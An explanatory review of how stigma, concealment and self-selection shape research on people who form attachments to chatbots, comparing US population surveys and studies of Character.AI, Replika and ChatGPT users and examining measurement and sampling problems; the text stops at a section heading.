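# Stigma and self-selection in who forms attachments to conversational AI

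## What attachment, stigma and self-selection mean here

Conversational AI is software that answers in ordinary language, and some users come to treat it as a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner. These bonds are hard to study for two connected reasons. Many people look down on them, so some users who have one hide it. People also choose whether to use a chatbot and whether to talk to a researcher about it, so the people researchers hear from may differ from the rest.

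Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed a 24-year-old man from the Brazilian countryside whose romantic partner was ChatGPT for between six months and a year. He kept the relationship secret, and told them the worst part was that "you can't tell anyone", because people would call him crazy. Something he had once confided to a girlfriend had spread to all his friends, and he thought his secrets were safer with a large company, to which he was one stranger among many.

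Several kinds of research could miss this man's romance with ChatGPT. A survey of the general population would count him only if it reached him and he answered truthfully, and research on online forums would include him only if he posted. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has handled his conversations, but its analysts would have to pick out a romance from a mass of ordinary chats. A therapist's notes would mention it only if he had told the therapist. He is in the literature because he agreed to an interview with Chen and Hiniker, who advertised on Reddit, the Chinese platform RedNote and Discord chat groups, approached people who had spoken publicly about such relationships, and paid $30 per interview. A man with the same history who scrolled past the advertisement would be missing from their study.

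### From trying a chatbot to depending on one

Companion apps are built to provide company. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (Vidler and Middleweek, 2026) describes AI companions as chatbots that hold personal, two-way conversations, that users shape into partner-like characters, and that firms market for friendship, emotional support and romance. Well-known examples are Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, and Character.AI. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are chatbots built for many tasks. People's use of the two kinds overlaps more than the advertising suggests, since some people confide in ChatGPT and some ask Replika for practical help. Earlier research had tended to sort people by the product's label, so *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) studied heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika side by side. A study confined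 to companion apps would miss people who confide in general-purpose assistants.

The most basic measure is whether someone has ever tried any chatbot, which researchers usually ask in a single question. Companion use is narrower and means using any chatbot for company, emotional support, friendship or romance, whether or not a bond forms. Surveys measure it by asking what people use the chatbot for and how often. Manoli and colleagues, for instance, admitted only people who had used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week for at least a month. But hours of use are a poor measure of feeling. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people with similar amounts of use can enjoy a chatbot casually, get a little extra reassurance from it, or rely on it as a central part of how they cope with distress.

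In the broad sense, an attachment is a felt bond with a chatbot. A person may show it by seeking the chatbot out for comfort, treating it as someone, or suffering when they lose it. Psychologists also use an older, stricter sense, in which attachment is a system for staying safe. The person keeps close to a protective figure, protests at separation, retreats to the figure under threat (a "safe haven") and explores from it when no threat is near (a "secure base"). *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) uses this stricter sense, so a lasting, selective and rewarding bond does not qualify if it lacks the safe-haven and secure-base functions. Some researchers require less. *Human-AI attachment* describes a test with three parts: the person seeks closeness to the AI when upset, feels marked distress at separation, and consistently finds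 safety or comfort in it.

The questionnaires define attachment even more loosely. Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2025), in *Attachment to artificial intelligence*, built a 15-item scale that covers emotional closeness, social substitution (turning to AI in place of people) and normative regard (moral consideration for the AI). A respondent could presumably score points for normative regard without ever having gone to a chatbot for comfort. The core measure in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) is the sadness users felt each week when their conversations ended.

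Problematic dependence means reliance that a person struggles to control and that causes harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured it on two scales. The emotional dependence scale covers a sense of needing the chatbot and distress at separation from it, which another study counts as attachment. The problematic use scale covers excessive and compulsive use that harms physical, mental or social well-being.

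Other scales have little to do with emotional bonds. The eight-item scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* covers matters such as excessive trust in the chatbot's answers, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without it, and has no clinical cut-off. A student who feels unable to write an essay without ChatGPT might score high on this scale without feeling any attachment to the software. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably, sometimes without defining them. One study's stated subject was reliance, but it actually examined emotional bonding.

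In *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, the neurologist Shaheen Lakhan (2026) distinguishes more clearly between attachment, dependency and frequency of use. Attachment is the emotional weight of one particular relationship, while dependency is reliance on AI, whatever its persona. Frequency describes only how intensely someone uses AI. On this view, a person can have a strong attachment and still function well in daily life, and may even benefit from the attachment.

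A study of one group therefore does not describe another. A sample of everyone who has tried a chatbot may contain so few attached people that they barely affect the averages, while a sample of people with high dependence scores leaves out attached people who are doing well. Published figures for how common "AI relationships" are differ partly because researchers asked questions that pick out different groups.

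### Stigma, shame and concealment

In his 1963 book *Stigma*, the sociologist Erving Goffman used the term for an attribute that is "deeply discrediting". He added that an attribute discredits a person only in relation to a stereotype of what such a person should be. Among the kinds of stigma he listed were blemishes of character, which other people see as weak will or unnatural passions and infer from a record of, for example, mental disorder or addiction. Where people disapprove of attachment to a chatbot, it seems to belong in this category.

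Goffman also distinguished the discredited, whose difference is visible or already known, from the discreditable, whose difference is neither. A discreditable person has to manage information by deciding whom to tell, when, and how much. Goffman's example is the former mental patient, accepted in good faith by people who would think less of him if they knew about his past.

A bond carried on by text on a phone is about as easy to conceal as a stigma can be. According to *If I Can See You* (2026), people discover someone's companionship by text or voice mainly when they overhear it, see the conversation or learn of it from the user. The study's participants imagined companions with bodies that bystanders could see through mixed-reality glasses. The presence of such a companion would reveal the relationship. So the man in Brazil is discreditable because of the technology he used, and a different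 product could change that.

Later researchers, working mostly on mental illness, split the idea further. Public stigma is other people's negative judgement. *Self-Stigma Among People With Mental Health Problems* divides it into stereotypes (shared beliefs about a group), prejudice (negative feelings towards it) and discrimination (treating its members worse). Quinn, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Examining Effects of Anticipated Stigma, Centrality, Salience, Internalization, and Outness*, define anticipated stigma as how likely a person thinks it is that others will devalue or avoid them if the hidden thing becomes known. Internalised shame, or self-stigma, occurs when people believe the public's view of their group is true of themselves. Concealment is the act of hiding the attachment from other people or from researchers. *Anticipated Stigma in Nursing* treats concealment as a possible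 outcome of anticipated stigma and leaves it out of the definition, which seems right, since people can expect to be judged and still speak up.

Anticipated stigma, concealment and shame do not always occur together. One participant in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) told their adult children about using AI for business but not about the romance, explaining that "for me it isn't a problem, but for them, it might be". This participant anticipated stigma and concealed part of their use, but apparently felt no shame. A 21-year-old woman in Chen and Hiniker's study began to feel ashamed after watching videos that mocked people who turn to AI for emotional support. A 20-year-old man lied to his artist friends to hide all his AI use, because they objected to AI of any kind.

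These terms may not fully apply to chatbot attachments. Quinn and colleagues developed their measures with people who had lived through mental illness, substance abuse, sexual assault, domestic violence or childhood abuse. An attachment to a chatbot may last three months and never become part of how a person sees themselves.

### Five filters

A published finding about people attached to chatbots covers only those who started using one, became attached, admitted it, joined a study, and stayed in it. Each of these five filters excludes some people, seldom at random.

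People start using conversational AI for reasons such as loneliness, curiosity or a video that made it look fun, so users may differ from non-users before their first conversation. Only some users become attached, and whatever disposes them to it, such as temperament, circumstances or the particular product, also distinguishes them from other users.

Whether people admit to an attachment depends on who is asking. The man in Brazil told two researchers what he felt he could not tell his friends. Others may not admit the attachment even to themselves, or may not think of it as a relationship, so a survey question that uses the word "partner" will not count them.

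Who joins a study depends on the researchers' rules as well as on people's willingness to come forward. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, recruited people with AI partners on the platform RedNote. To confirm that the relationships were real, they checked each candidate's profile, public posts and questionnaire answers, and required at least ten posts or comments about the AI partner. This is a reasonable safeguard against impostors, but it excludes anyone who keeps the relationship secret. The relationship also had to be ongoing, which would have excluded the man in Brazil, whose romance had ended. The team contacted more than 200 bloggers and vloggers to get 30 interviewees, and two candidates withdrew when they learned that the study involved recorded interviews. Chat histories have a similar problem. Vidler and Middleweek note that full transcripts are rarely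 available, and that those in circulation are self-selected and skewed towards sensational or boundary-testing exchanges.

Some people drop out after joining a study. Chen and Hiniker interviewed participants first, to build trust, and then invited them to share screenshots of key moments with their AI partner in a diary. Of the 16 participants, 12 kept the diary, one provided a complete chat log instead, and three did neither. In a study that runs for months, people may also quit because the chatbot bores them or because their lives have got worse, and researchers can't tell which from a blank questionnaire.

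These filters don't always apply in the same order. Forum users have already disclosed something by the time a researcher reads their posts, whereas survey respondents join the study first and are asked the awkward question later. The filters can also bias a sample in different directions. Shame could keep the unhappiest people out of a study while a wish to defend the relationship brings contented ones in, but distressed users could just as plausibly volunteer because they want someone to listen.

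### Selection bias and confounding

Self-selection causes two errors. Selection bias arises when the people in a study differ systematically from the people it is meant to describe. Confounding arises when an earlier difference affects both chatbot use and the outcome, so that its effect is mistaken for the chatbot's. Lakhan describes the standard worry that earlier distress or lack of support could lead to both reliance on a chatbot and a bad outcome.

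If researchers could question every adult in a town and everyone told the truth, there would be no selection bias in conclusions about that town. Confounding would remain, because lonely people might still be both more likely to use chatbots and more likely to be unhappy a year later. If researchers instead recruited volunteers and randomly assigned some of them a chatbot, they would deal with confounding, but the volunteers might be nothing like the man in Brazil. Roughly, then, who starts using chatbots and who becomes attached are sources of confounding, while who admits attachment, who joins a study and who stays in it are sources of selection bias.

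One study can include both randomized and self-selected comparisons. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Random assignment protects comparisons between these groups from confounding. Participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, however, so comparisons between heavy and light users can still be confounded. Everyone in the trial had also agreed to talk to a chatbot daily for four weeks, so the sample as a whole was self-selected.

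Surveys differ in how much self-selection their recruitment allows. For a probability panel, organisers invite people drawn at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, usually for pay. Manoli and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take studies for money, and through Facebook, Reddit and Discord. This is a sensible way to find heavy Replika users, but it gives no basis for estimating what share of the public they make up. Adjusting an opt-in sample to match the population's age and sex does not remove self-selection, because two women of 30 can differ in how lonely they are and how willing they are to talk about it. Random invitation reduces this problem, although many of those invited never reply. It does not ensure that people answer honestly. If a polling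 firm randomly selected the man in Brazil and asked whether he had ever had a romantic relationship with an AI, he could still tick "no".

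## Population surveys of who turns to chatbots for company

Population surveys can count people who would never post on a forum or answer a researcher's advertisement. The surveys described here are all from the United States, and their headline figures range from 4% of adults to 72% of teenagers. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked. Surveys that asked about roughly the same thing tend to agree, except on romance.

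The lowest figure comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of adults by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. The highest comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of teenagers by Common Sense Media, a charity that opposes the use of AI companions by anyone under 18. Pew also surveyed teenagers for *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). Elon University hired the polling firm YouGov for *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026). The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* is based on a survey by researchers at Brigham Young University.

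| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults, probability panel | Uses chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | As above | As above | Uses chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| McClain and colleagues | 25 September–9 October 2025 | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17, probability panel | Has ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
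| Institute for Family Studies | Published 2025 | 2,969 adults, online quota sample | Has ever chatted with a simulated romantic partner | 19% |
| Rainie and Husser | 18–22 May 2026 | 4,031 internet-using adults, opt-in panel | Used AI for any of seven purposes in the past six months | 27% |
| Robb and Mann | 30 April–14 May 2025 | 1,060 teenagers aged 13–17: 719 from a probability panel, 341 opt-in | Has ever used an AI companion | 72% |

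### Company and emotional support among adults

Gottfried and colleagues first asked people whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49% did. They then asked those users, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" Of these users, 20% said yes to "for emotional support or advice" and 8% to "for companionship". These come to 10% and 4% of all adults, so mistaking shares of users for shares of all adults would double the apparent rates.

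Rainie and Husser define companion use much more broadly. They count people as "AI companion users" if they had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes. The full report, which the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) published under the same title, lists these as amusement, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, companionship when lonely, discussing feelings, role-playing situations, and romantic chat. YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet users and matched them down to 4,031 who resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education. The survey found that 27% of internet-using adults are companion users by this definition.

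Entertainment may account for much of that 27%. In this group, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves, and 38% had used it for personal advice, the next most common of the seven purposes. The published tables don't show how many people qualified only because they used AI for entertainment, but the share could be as high as 62%. When Rainie and Husser asked the group to describe their relationship with AI, 45% called it just a tool, like a search engine or calculator. One person counted as a companion user wrote that "the idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me".

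The narrower purposes are more comparable with Pew's. Of Elon's group, 20% had used AI for companionship when lonely, which is 5.4% of internet-using adults (20% of 27%). The share of all adults would be slightly lower, and close to Pew's 4%, because some adults don't use the internet. By the same arithmetic, about 10% of internet-using adults had asked AI for personal advice, the same as Pew's figure for emotional support or advice, and about 2.4% had used it for romantic chat.

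This agreement may be partly luck. Rainie and Husser asked about the past six months, while Pew's "do you ever" wording has no time limit but suggests a current habit. Someone whose attachment ended eight months ago should say no to the first question but could reasonably answer yes or no to the second. Still, a probability panel and an opt-in panel produced similar figures, which is some evidence that the type of panel did not distort this estimate much.

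Small changes in wording can change survey results even when the same people answer on the same day. In Elon's group, 20% ticked companionship when lonely, 23% said they had used AI when lonely or depressed, and 38% agreed that "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". The last figure would mean that about 10% of internet-using adults turn to AI for company, nearly double the share implied by the first. People tend to agree with statements in a questionnaire, which may explain some of the difference.

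Self-selection could also affect Pew's figures, even though people were invited at random. The cumulative response rate for the adult survey, which accounts for people who never joined the panel or later left it, was 3%. Gottfried and colleagues weighted respondents to match the population on characteristics such as age, education, religion, voting and volunteering, but not loneliness. Lonely people might be less willing than others to join a panel, or might have more time for surveys, so the 4% could be too high or too low. On the other hand, 4,930 of the 5,119 respondents answered online with no interviewer listening, which should make it easier to say yes to an embarrassing question.

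### Teenagers

The 72% in Robb and Mann includes any teenager who had used an AI companion even once. Before asking, they told respondents that companions were "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with". The definition gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, included ChatGPT and Claude when used as companions, and excluded homework helpers. A 13-year-old who had asked ChatGPT about an essay and then chatted with it about a film had to decide whether that counted.

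Robb told Education Week (2025) that some of the teenagers might have confused companions with the language models behind them, though he thought a lot of them were probably using companions anyway. A Pew survey about five months later supports his doubt. In it, 64% of teenagers told McClain and colleagues that they used AI chatbots at all. Companion users should be a subset of chatbot users, yet the earlier figure for companions was higher, by more than sampling error alone can explain. However, some teenagers who had tried a companion once may not have thought of themselves as chatbot users.

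The two surveys agree on narrower questions. Robb and Mann found that 33% of teenagers used companions for some kind of social interaction or relationship, including 12% who used them for emotional or mental health support. McClain and colleagues also put use for "emotional support or advice" at 12%. In Robb and Mann's survey, 9% of teenagers had a companion as a friend or best friend and 8% used one for romantic or flirtatious interactions, while 46% saw companions as a tool or program.

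More children report emotional use of AI when a survey describes it in milder terms. In March 2026 the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of the 86% who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32% of all the children surveyed, compared with Pew's 12%. Use may have grown between the two surveys, and their age ranges differed, but a child can also ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend without thinking of it as emotional support.

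Some teenagers in Pew's survey may have denied getting emotional support or advice from chatbots because they thought a parent might see their screen. McClain and colleagues reached the teenagers through their parents, who gave permission and filled in their own questionnaire. Only 18% of those parents said they would be comfortable with their teenager using a chatbot this way.

### Simulated romantic partners

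The Brigham Young figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. According to the Institute for Family Studies, 19% of American adults say they have chatted with "an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner", about eight times the 2.4% of internet-using adults in Elon's survey who had used AI for romantic chat.

Some of the difference must come from the questions, since one covers a lifetime and the other six months. "Meant to simulate a romantic partner" also describes the product, so it includes someone who spent ten minutes chatting with a flirtatious character out of curiosity, whereas Elon's respondents reported what they had used AI for. Still, some people did much more than try an AI partner once. Dolan (2025), in *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health*, reports that people who had chatted with AI partners spent an average of about 50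 minutes a week on it.

The type of panel is a less obvious explanation. The Brigham Young researchers used a quota sample, filling set numbers of places by age, gender and race instead of inviting people at random. Elon's sample was also self-selected, yet its figure was far lower.

The 19% is also high relative to how many people use chatbots at all. Even in February 2026, when 49% of adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they used chatbots, 19% of adults would have been nearly four in ten users. Only 3% of adults said they used Character.AI. There are many other apps, and ChatGPT can play a lover too, but they could explain the gap only if a lot of people had tried such chats and then stopped or forgotten about them.

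*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up survey, studied young adults who were dating, engaged or married. According to Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, which published the report with the Institute for Family Studies, the sample was 2,431 people aged 18 to 30. The institute reports that 15% regularly interacted with chatbots that simulate a romantic partner, and that another 20% to 30% had at least experimented with them. Pew's figure for companionship of every kind, among all adults under 30, is 7%. People who use a romantic chatbot for sex or amusement might not call it companionship, which could account for part of the gap. According to Deseret News (2026), the report acknowledges that exact prevalence is hard to measure.

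Dolan notes that in the earlier survey, people in committed relationships were more likely than single people to report using romantic chatbots. This does not fit the stereotype of a lonely single user. The difference may be real, since some people may want novelty or attention that their partner does not give them. It could also be partly an artefact, because respondents who tick yes without reading will tend to report both a human partner and an artificial one. The follow-up included no single people, so it cannot show whether the difference is real.

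### Age, gender, race and income

Youth is the only characteristic associated with more use in all the adult surveys. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives these shares of all adults:

| Age | Emotional support or advice | Companionship |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 1% |

Use of chatbots for companionship drops at around age 50. In Elon's survey, 36% of people under 30 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 qualified as using chatbots for companionship, compared with 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of those 65 and over. In the Brigham Young survey, more than one in four adults under 30 had chatted with a simulated romantic partner, compared with 19% of adults overall.

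Younger people use chatbots more for everything, but that does not fully explain why they use them more for companionship. Among chatbot users, about a tenth of those under 50 and about a twentieth of those over 50 use them for companionship, based on dividing Pew's companionship figures by the share of each age group that uses chatbots. Still, 29% of Elon's companion users were 50 or over. Many of them may have been looking for entertainment. Of those aged 45 and over, 72% had used AI to amuse themselves and 55% described it as just a tool.

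The surveys disagree about gender. Gottfried and colleagues found no difference between men and women in using chatbots for companionship, though women were slightly more likely to use them for emotional support or advice. In Pew's survey of teenagers, boys and girls used chatbots at similar rates and for much the same purposes. In Robb and Mann's survey, girls were slightly more likely to have used a companion; 25% of girls and 31% of boys never had. In Elon's survey, 30% of men and 24% of women qualified as companion users. *Secret Soulmates* also found slightly higher use among men.

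Use of AI for amusement could account for the whole gender gap in the Elon survey. When the results are converted into shares of all internet-using men and women, about 22% of men and 14% of women had used AI for this purpose. Men and women were almost equally likely to have discussed their feelings with AI (about 8% and 9%) or asked it for personal advice (about 10% each). Men were more likely to have used it for companionship when lonely (7% against 4%) and for romantic chat (3% against 1%), although these figures are based on fairly small numbers of people. These results give no reason to expect the female majority that researchers find in some online forums.

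Where the surveys report race, White respondents are less likely than Black or Hispanic respondents to use chatbots in these ways. Among Pew's teenagers, 21% of Black, 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White respondents had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, although Pew does not treat the difference between Hispanic and White teenagers as meaningful. In Elon's survey, 31% of Black, 32% of Hispanic and 26% of White adults qualified as companion users. The relative difference was greater for companionship when lonely, at roughly 9% of Black and 4% of White internet users. Access does not seem to explain the difference among adults, since Pew found that 49% of Black, 49% of Hispanic and 46% of White adults used chatbots. Asian adults were the most likely to use chatbots, at 70%, but the surveys publish no separate figure for how many do so for company.

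Poorer people may be less likely than richer people to use chatbots, but more likely to use them for company once they do. Pew found that chatbot use rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of upper-income adults. Among those who qualified for Elon's survey, 24% of people with incomes under $50,000 had turned to AI when lonely, compared with 15% of people with incomes of $100,000 or more. The share of people who qualified did not rise or fall steadily with education: it was 24% for those with a high-school education or less, 31% for those with some college, 29% for those with a four-year degree and 25% for those with a postgraduate degree.

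Few of these surveys measured loneliness separately from chatbot use, so its role is harder to determine. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 45% of children who used AI and often or sometimes felt lonely had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely.

### Signs of attachment

Most of these questions measure companion use, but in Elon's survey, Rainie and Husser also asked about the bond. Of the companion users, 31% considered AI a friend and another 15% said it was more complicated. When the same people were given a different set of answers, only 17% chose the option that AI had "become somewhat like a friend or confidante". Some people who call AI a friend in response to a yes-or-no question seem to prefer a middle option when they have one, saying that AI is mostly a tool with which they sometimes have friendly conversations.

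The question closest to attachment was how people would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Twenty-four per cent would miss it a lot, 40% would miss it a bit and 36% would not miss it at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up about 6.5% of internet-using adults. They included 32% of companion users under 45 but only 10% of older ones, and 44% of those who used AI daily. Missing something a lot is weaker than the distress at separation that psychologists look for, and people might also miss a good search engine a lot. The 6.5% is therefore better read as a rough upper figure for strong attachment among the people this survey reached than as a count.

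Thirty-nine per cent of the group told AI things they would not tell other people. The figure was 47% among roughly the least sociable third and 32% among the most sociable. These figures measure confiding in AI rather than concealing an attachment to it, since someone might tell ChatGPT about a debt they hide from their family but be open about using ChatGPT. *Secret Soulmates* comes closer to measuring concealment. According to Deseret News, most of the young adults with a regular AI partner kept at least some aspect of that relationship from their human partner.

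Anticipated stigma does not appear to keep many people from using chatbots altogether. When Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users why they didn't use them, 3% said fear of being judged was a major reason and 11% said it was a minor one. But the question was about chatbots in general, and people who would admit to using one for recipes may feel differently about using one as a romantic partner.

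### Careless, dishonest and automated respondents

Stigma should lower these figures, but people who click through surveys without reading, or lie to qualify for payment, can raise them. They distort the results most when the behaviour is rare, because a few false yeses can outnumber the true ones.

In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), Kennedy and colleagues at Pew examined six online survey sources and classed 4% to 7% of respondents in the opt-in sources as bogus, compared with 1% in panels that recruited by post. Bogus respondents tended to give positive answers whatever the question, and most passed a standard attention check.

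Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter, in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), described a test in which Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve per cent of those under 30 and 24% of those who identified as Hispanic said yes, although the true share rounds to zero. In another opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

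Young adults and Hispanic adults are also among the groups with the highest companion use in the opt-in surveys. Pew's probability panel shows an age gradient too, so bogus answers cannot have created it, but they may have exaggerated it in the opt-in surveys. Bogus answers may also have inflated the 19% who reported chatting with a simulated romantic partner, though nobody has tested this by asking a probability panel the same question.

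Elon's design had the same risk. A person clicking at random could easily tick one of the seven purposes, and screening would then concentrate such people in the final 1,000. The list of chatbots people might have used included Doubao, which is popular in China but little known in the United States. Almost nobody ticked it, which is reassuring because random clickers would have ticked it more often.

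Pollsters remove some bad respondents before they publish. Pew discarded seven people from its adult survey after looking for those who left many questions blank or always chose the first or last answer. NORC, the research organisation that ran Robb and Mann's survey, removed 11 interviews for skipped questions, implausible speed or identical answers down a grid. These checks catch careless people, but a language model can avoid these patterns. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, the political scientist Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered questionnaires as an invented person and passed 99.8% of attention checks.

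Westwood showed what such an agent can do but did not measure how many are already answering commercial surveys. It is also unclear how they would answer questions about companionship. An agent playing a lonely 25-year-old might claim to have an AI friend because that fits the persona, and an operator paid only for completed questionnaires has a reason to have it give answers that qualify for the survey. Recruitment by post makes it much harder to enrol hundreds of invented people, but it cannot stop a real panel member from asking a chatbot to fill in the survey.

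## Surveys of recruited users and their motives

Even a large population survey reaches few people who use chatbots for company. In Pew's survey, 4% of adults did so, or only about 200 respondents, and fewer still would be attached. Researchers who want to know why people form these bonds therefore recruit existing users, usually through paid survey sites or online communities. This gives them enough users to compare with one another, but their findings depend a good deal on where they recruit and on their eligibility criteria.

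### Character.AI users and the gap in motives

The largest of these surveys covers Character.AI, where users talk to characters that they or other users have written, such as fictional heroes, lovers and therapists. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon recruited native English speakers in the United States through Prolific. They accepted only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. Of the 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 qualified and 1,131 finished the ten-minute survey, for which they received $4. Of those who finished, 237 also donated their chat histories, a total of 4,664 sessions, for another $20.

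In the survey, 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their single main use of character chatbots, but 51.0% used a term such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords. Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companion-like.

Some of this gap comes from the questions. The first question allowed only one answer, so someone who used Character.AI mostly for fun and a little for company had to choose. The option the researchers call companionship did not contain that word. According to the supplement to the version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), it described chatbots as "a personal, human-like means of interaction with social value", or as a way to strengthen interactions with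 other people. A lonely person might not think that described them. But the keyword question gave "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, and anyone who copied "friend" or "partner" would probably have counted as a companion user.

Embarrassment is a less convincing explanation for the difference between 12% and 51%, because the same people gave both answers in the same anonymous survey. Someone too embarrassed to tick a box about social value would be unlikely to type "boyfriend" in the same survey. Embarrassment may matter more for romance. Only 11.8% of participants described the relationship in romantic terms, whereas romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0% of donated sessions. But a few users could account for many of those sessions, and people can role-play romance without considering the chatbot a partner.

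People may also have come for fun and become attached over time. If so, long-standing users should have described the chatbots as friends or partners more often than newer users did, but the coefficient for length of use was small (0.02) and not statistically significant. However, the survey excluded everyone in their first month of use, so it would have missed any such change in the first few weeks.

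The 92.9% figure depends most on the classifier. One language model summarised each session and another sorted the summaries by type of use. Three human annotators agreed with the sorting 93% of the time, which is good. But donors contributed about 20 sessions each, and a donor counted towards the figure if a single session was labelled companion-like. If the classifier wrongly gave 3% of sessions that label, at random, 46% of people with 20 sessions would be counted by mistake alone.

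The software also had to distinguish fiction from users' personal disclosures. In one session labelled as emotional and social support, the user sought reassurance from a wise being about carrying on a legacy and playing a role in "an ongoing conflict". Those sound like a character's troubles. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companion-like talk can arise within role-play.

The paper also reports that only 47.8% of people who named a main use other than companionship had a companion-like conversation. This is inconsistent with the 92.9% figure for all donors. Even if all of the roughly 133 participants who named companionship had donated chats and had such conversations, the total would be only 77% of donors.

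The 51% is probably the most useful of the three figures, since it allows for mixed motives and rests on people's own words. But it counts people who called a chatbot something like a friend after seeing that word in the question, and many of them may not be attached in any stronger sense.

### Well-being among Character.AI users

Participants who named companionship as their main use reported lower well-being than the others, as measured by six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. The coefficient was −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25), about the same as for being single (−0.47). The association was weaker when the researchers identified companion use from keywords (−0.32) or from the share of companion-like sessions (−0.27, after correcting for who donated chats).

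More intense use of any kind was associated with higher well-being (0.27), which seems inconsistent with these results, but the intensity scale measures feelings as well as time. One of its seven items, "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots", averaged 4.10 on a seven-point scale, with widely varying answers. Users who feel no shame therefore score higher on intensity, and they may also be happier for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. In the analysis that used chat histories to identify companion use, the association between intensity and well-being disappeared.

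The association between naming companionship and low well-being was stronger among people who used the chatbots more intensely (an interaction of −0.31) and among those who confided in them more (−0.38). Neither interaction was significant when the researchers identified companion use from keywords, so both findings depend on the 12% who selected companionship in a single survey question.

The Stanford news article *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* describes people with few friends as feeling lonelier after seeking support from chatbots. But the study it covers surveyed each person only once, so it could not show whether their loneliness had changed. The paper notes that people who already feel low may be more likely to seek company from a chatbot and to use it heavily.

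There was a modest sign of this kind of self-selection. Participants with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship, by about 3 percentage points per standard deviation. Non-binary participants were 18 points more likely than women to do so. Single people were 5 points less likely to do so than people in relationships, which fits the Brigham Young finding that people in committed relationships reported more use of romantic chatbots.

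### Replika and ChatGPT users compared

A survey of one platform cannot show whether its users are unusual. Manoli and colleagues came closer by comparing 101 heavy users of Replika with 101 heavy users of ChatGPT. Participants from Prolific earned $9 an hour. Those from Facebook, Reddit and Discord only entered a raffle for a $20 gift card, and the survey took a median of 40 minutes, so they presumably cared about the subject.

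The two groups had similar personalities. Replika users were more depressed, by 0.37 standard deviations, a small to moderate difference. They also scored higher on loneliness (0.30) and anxiety (0.27), but these differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gaps in income (0.60) and education (0.51) were larger, and Replika users were lower on both. They were also older, with an average age of 39 compared with 32.

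Replika and ChatGPT users differed far more in their feelings about the chatbot than in their mental health. Replika users' average rating for love was 6.61, against 2.44 among ChatGPT users, a difference of 1.31 standard deviations. Their average for shame was only 1.45, against 0.91, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This low average is not good evidence that people attached to Replika feel little shame, because the researchers invited many of them through groups for Replika users, and someone deeply ashamed of the relationship seems unlikely to join such a group or to volunteer from it.

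ChatGPT users mostly treated their chatbot as an assistant, and "partner" came last among the 16 roles they ranked. But the researchers had selected them for heavy use, not emotional use. The comparison therefore shows how typical heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika differ, and provides little evidence of how people in love with those chatbots differ.

### Five kinds of relationship

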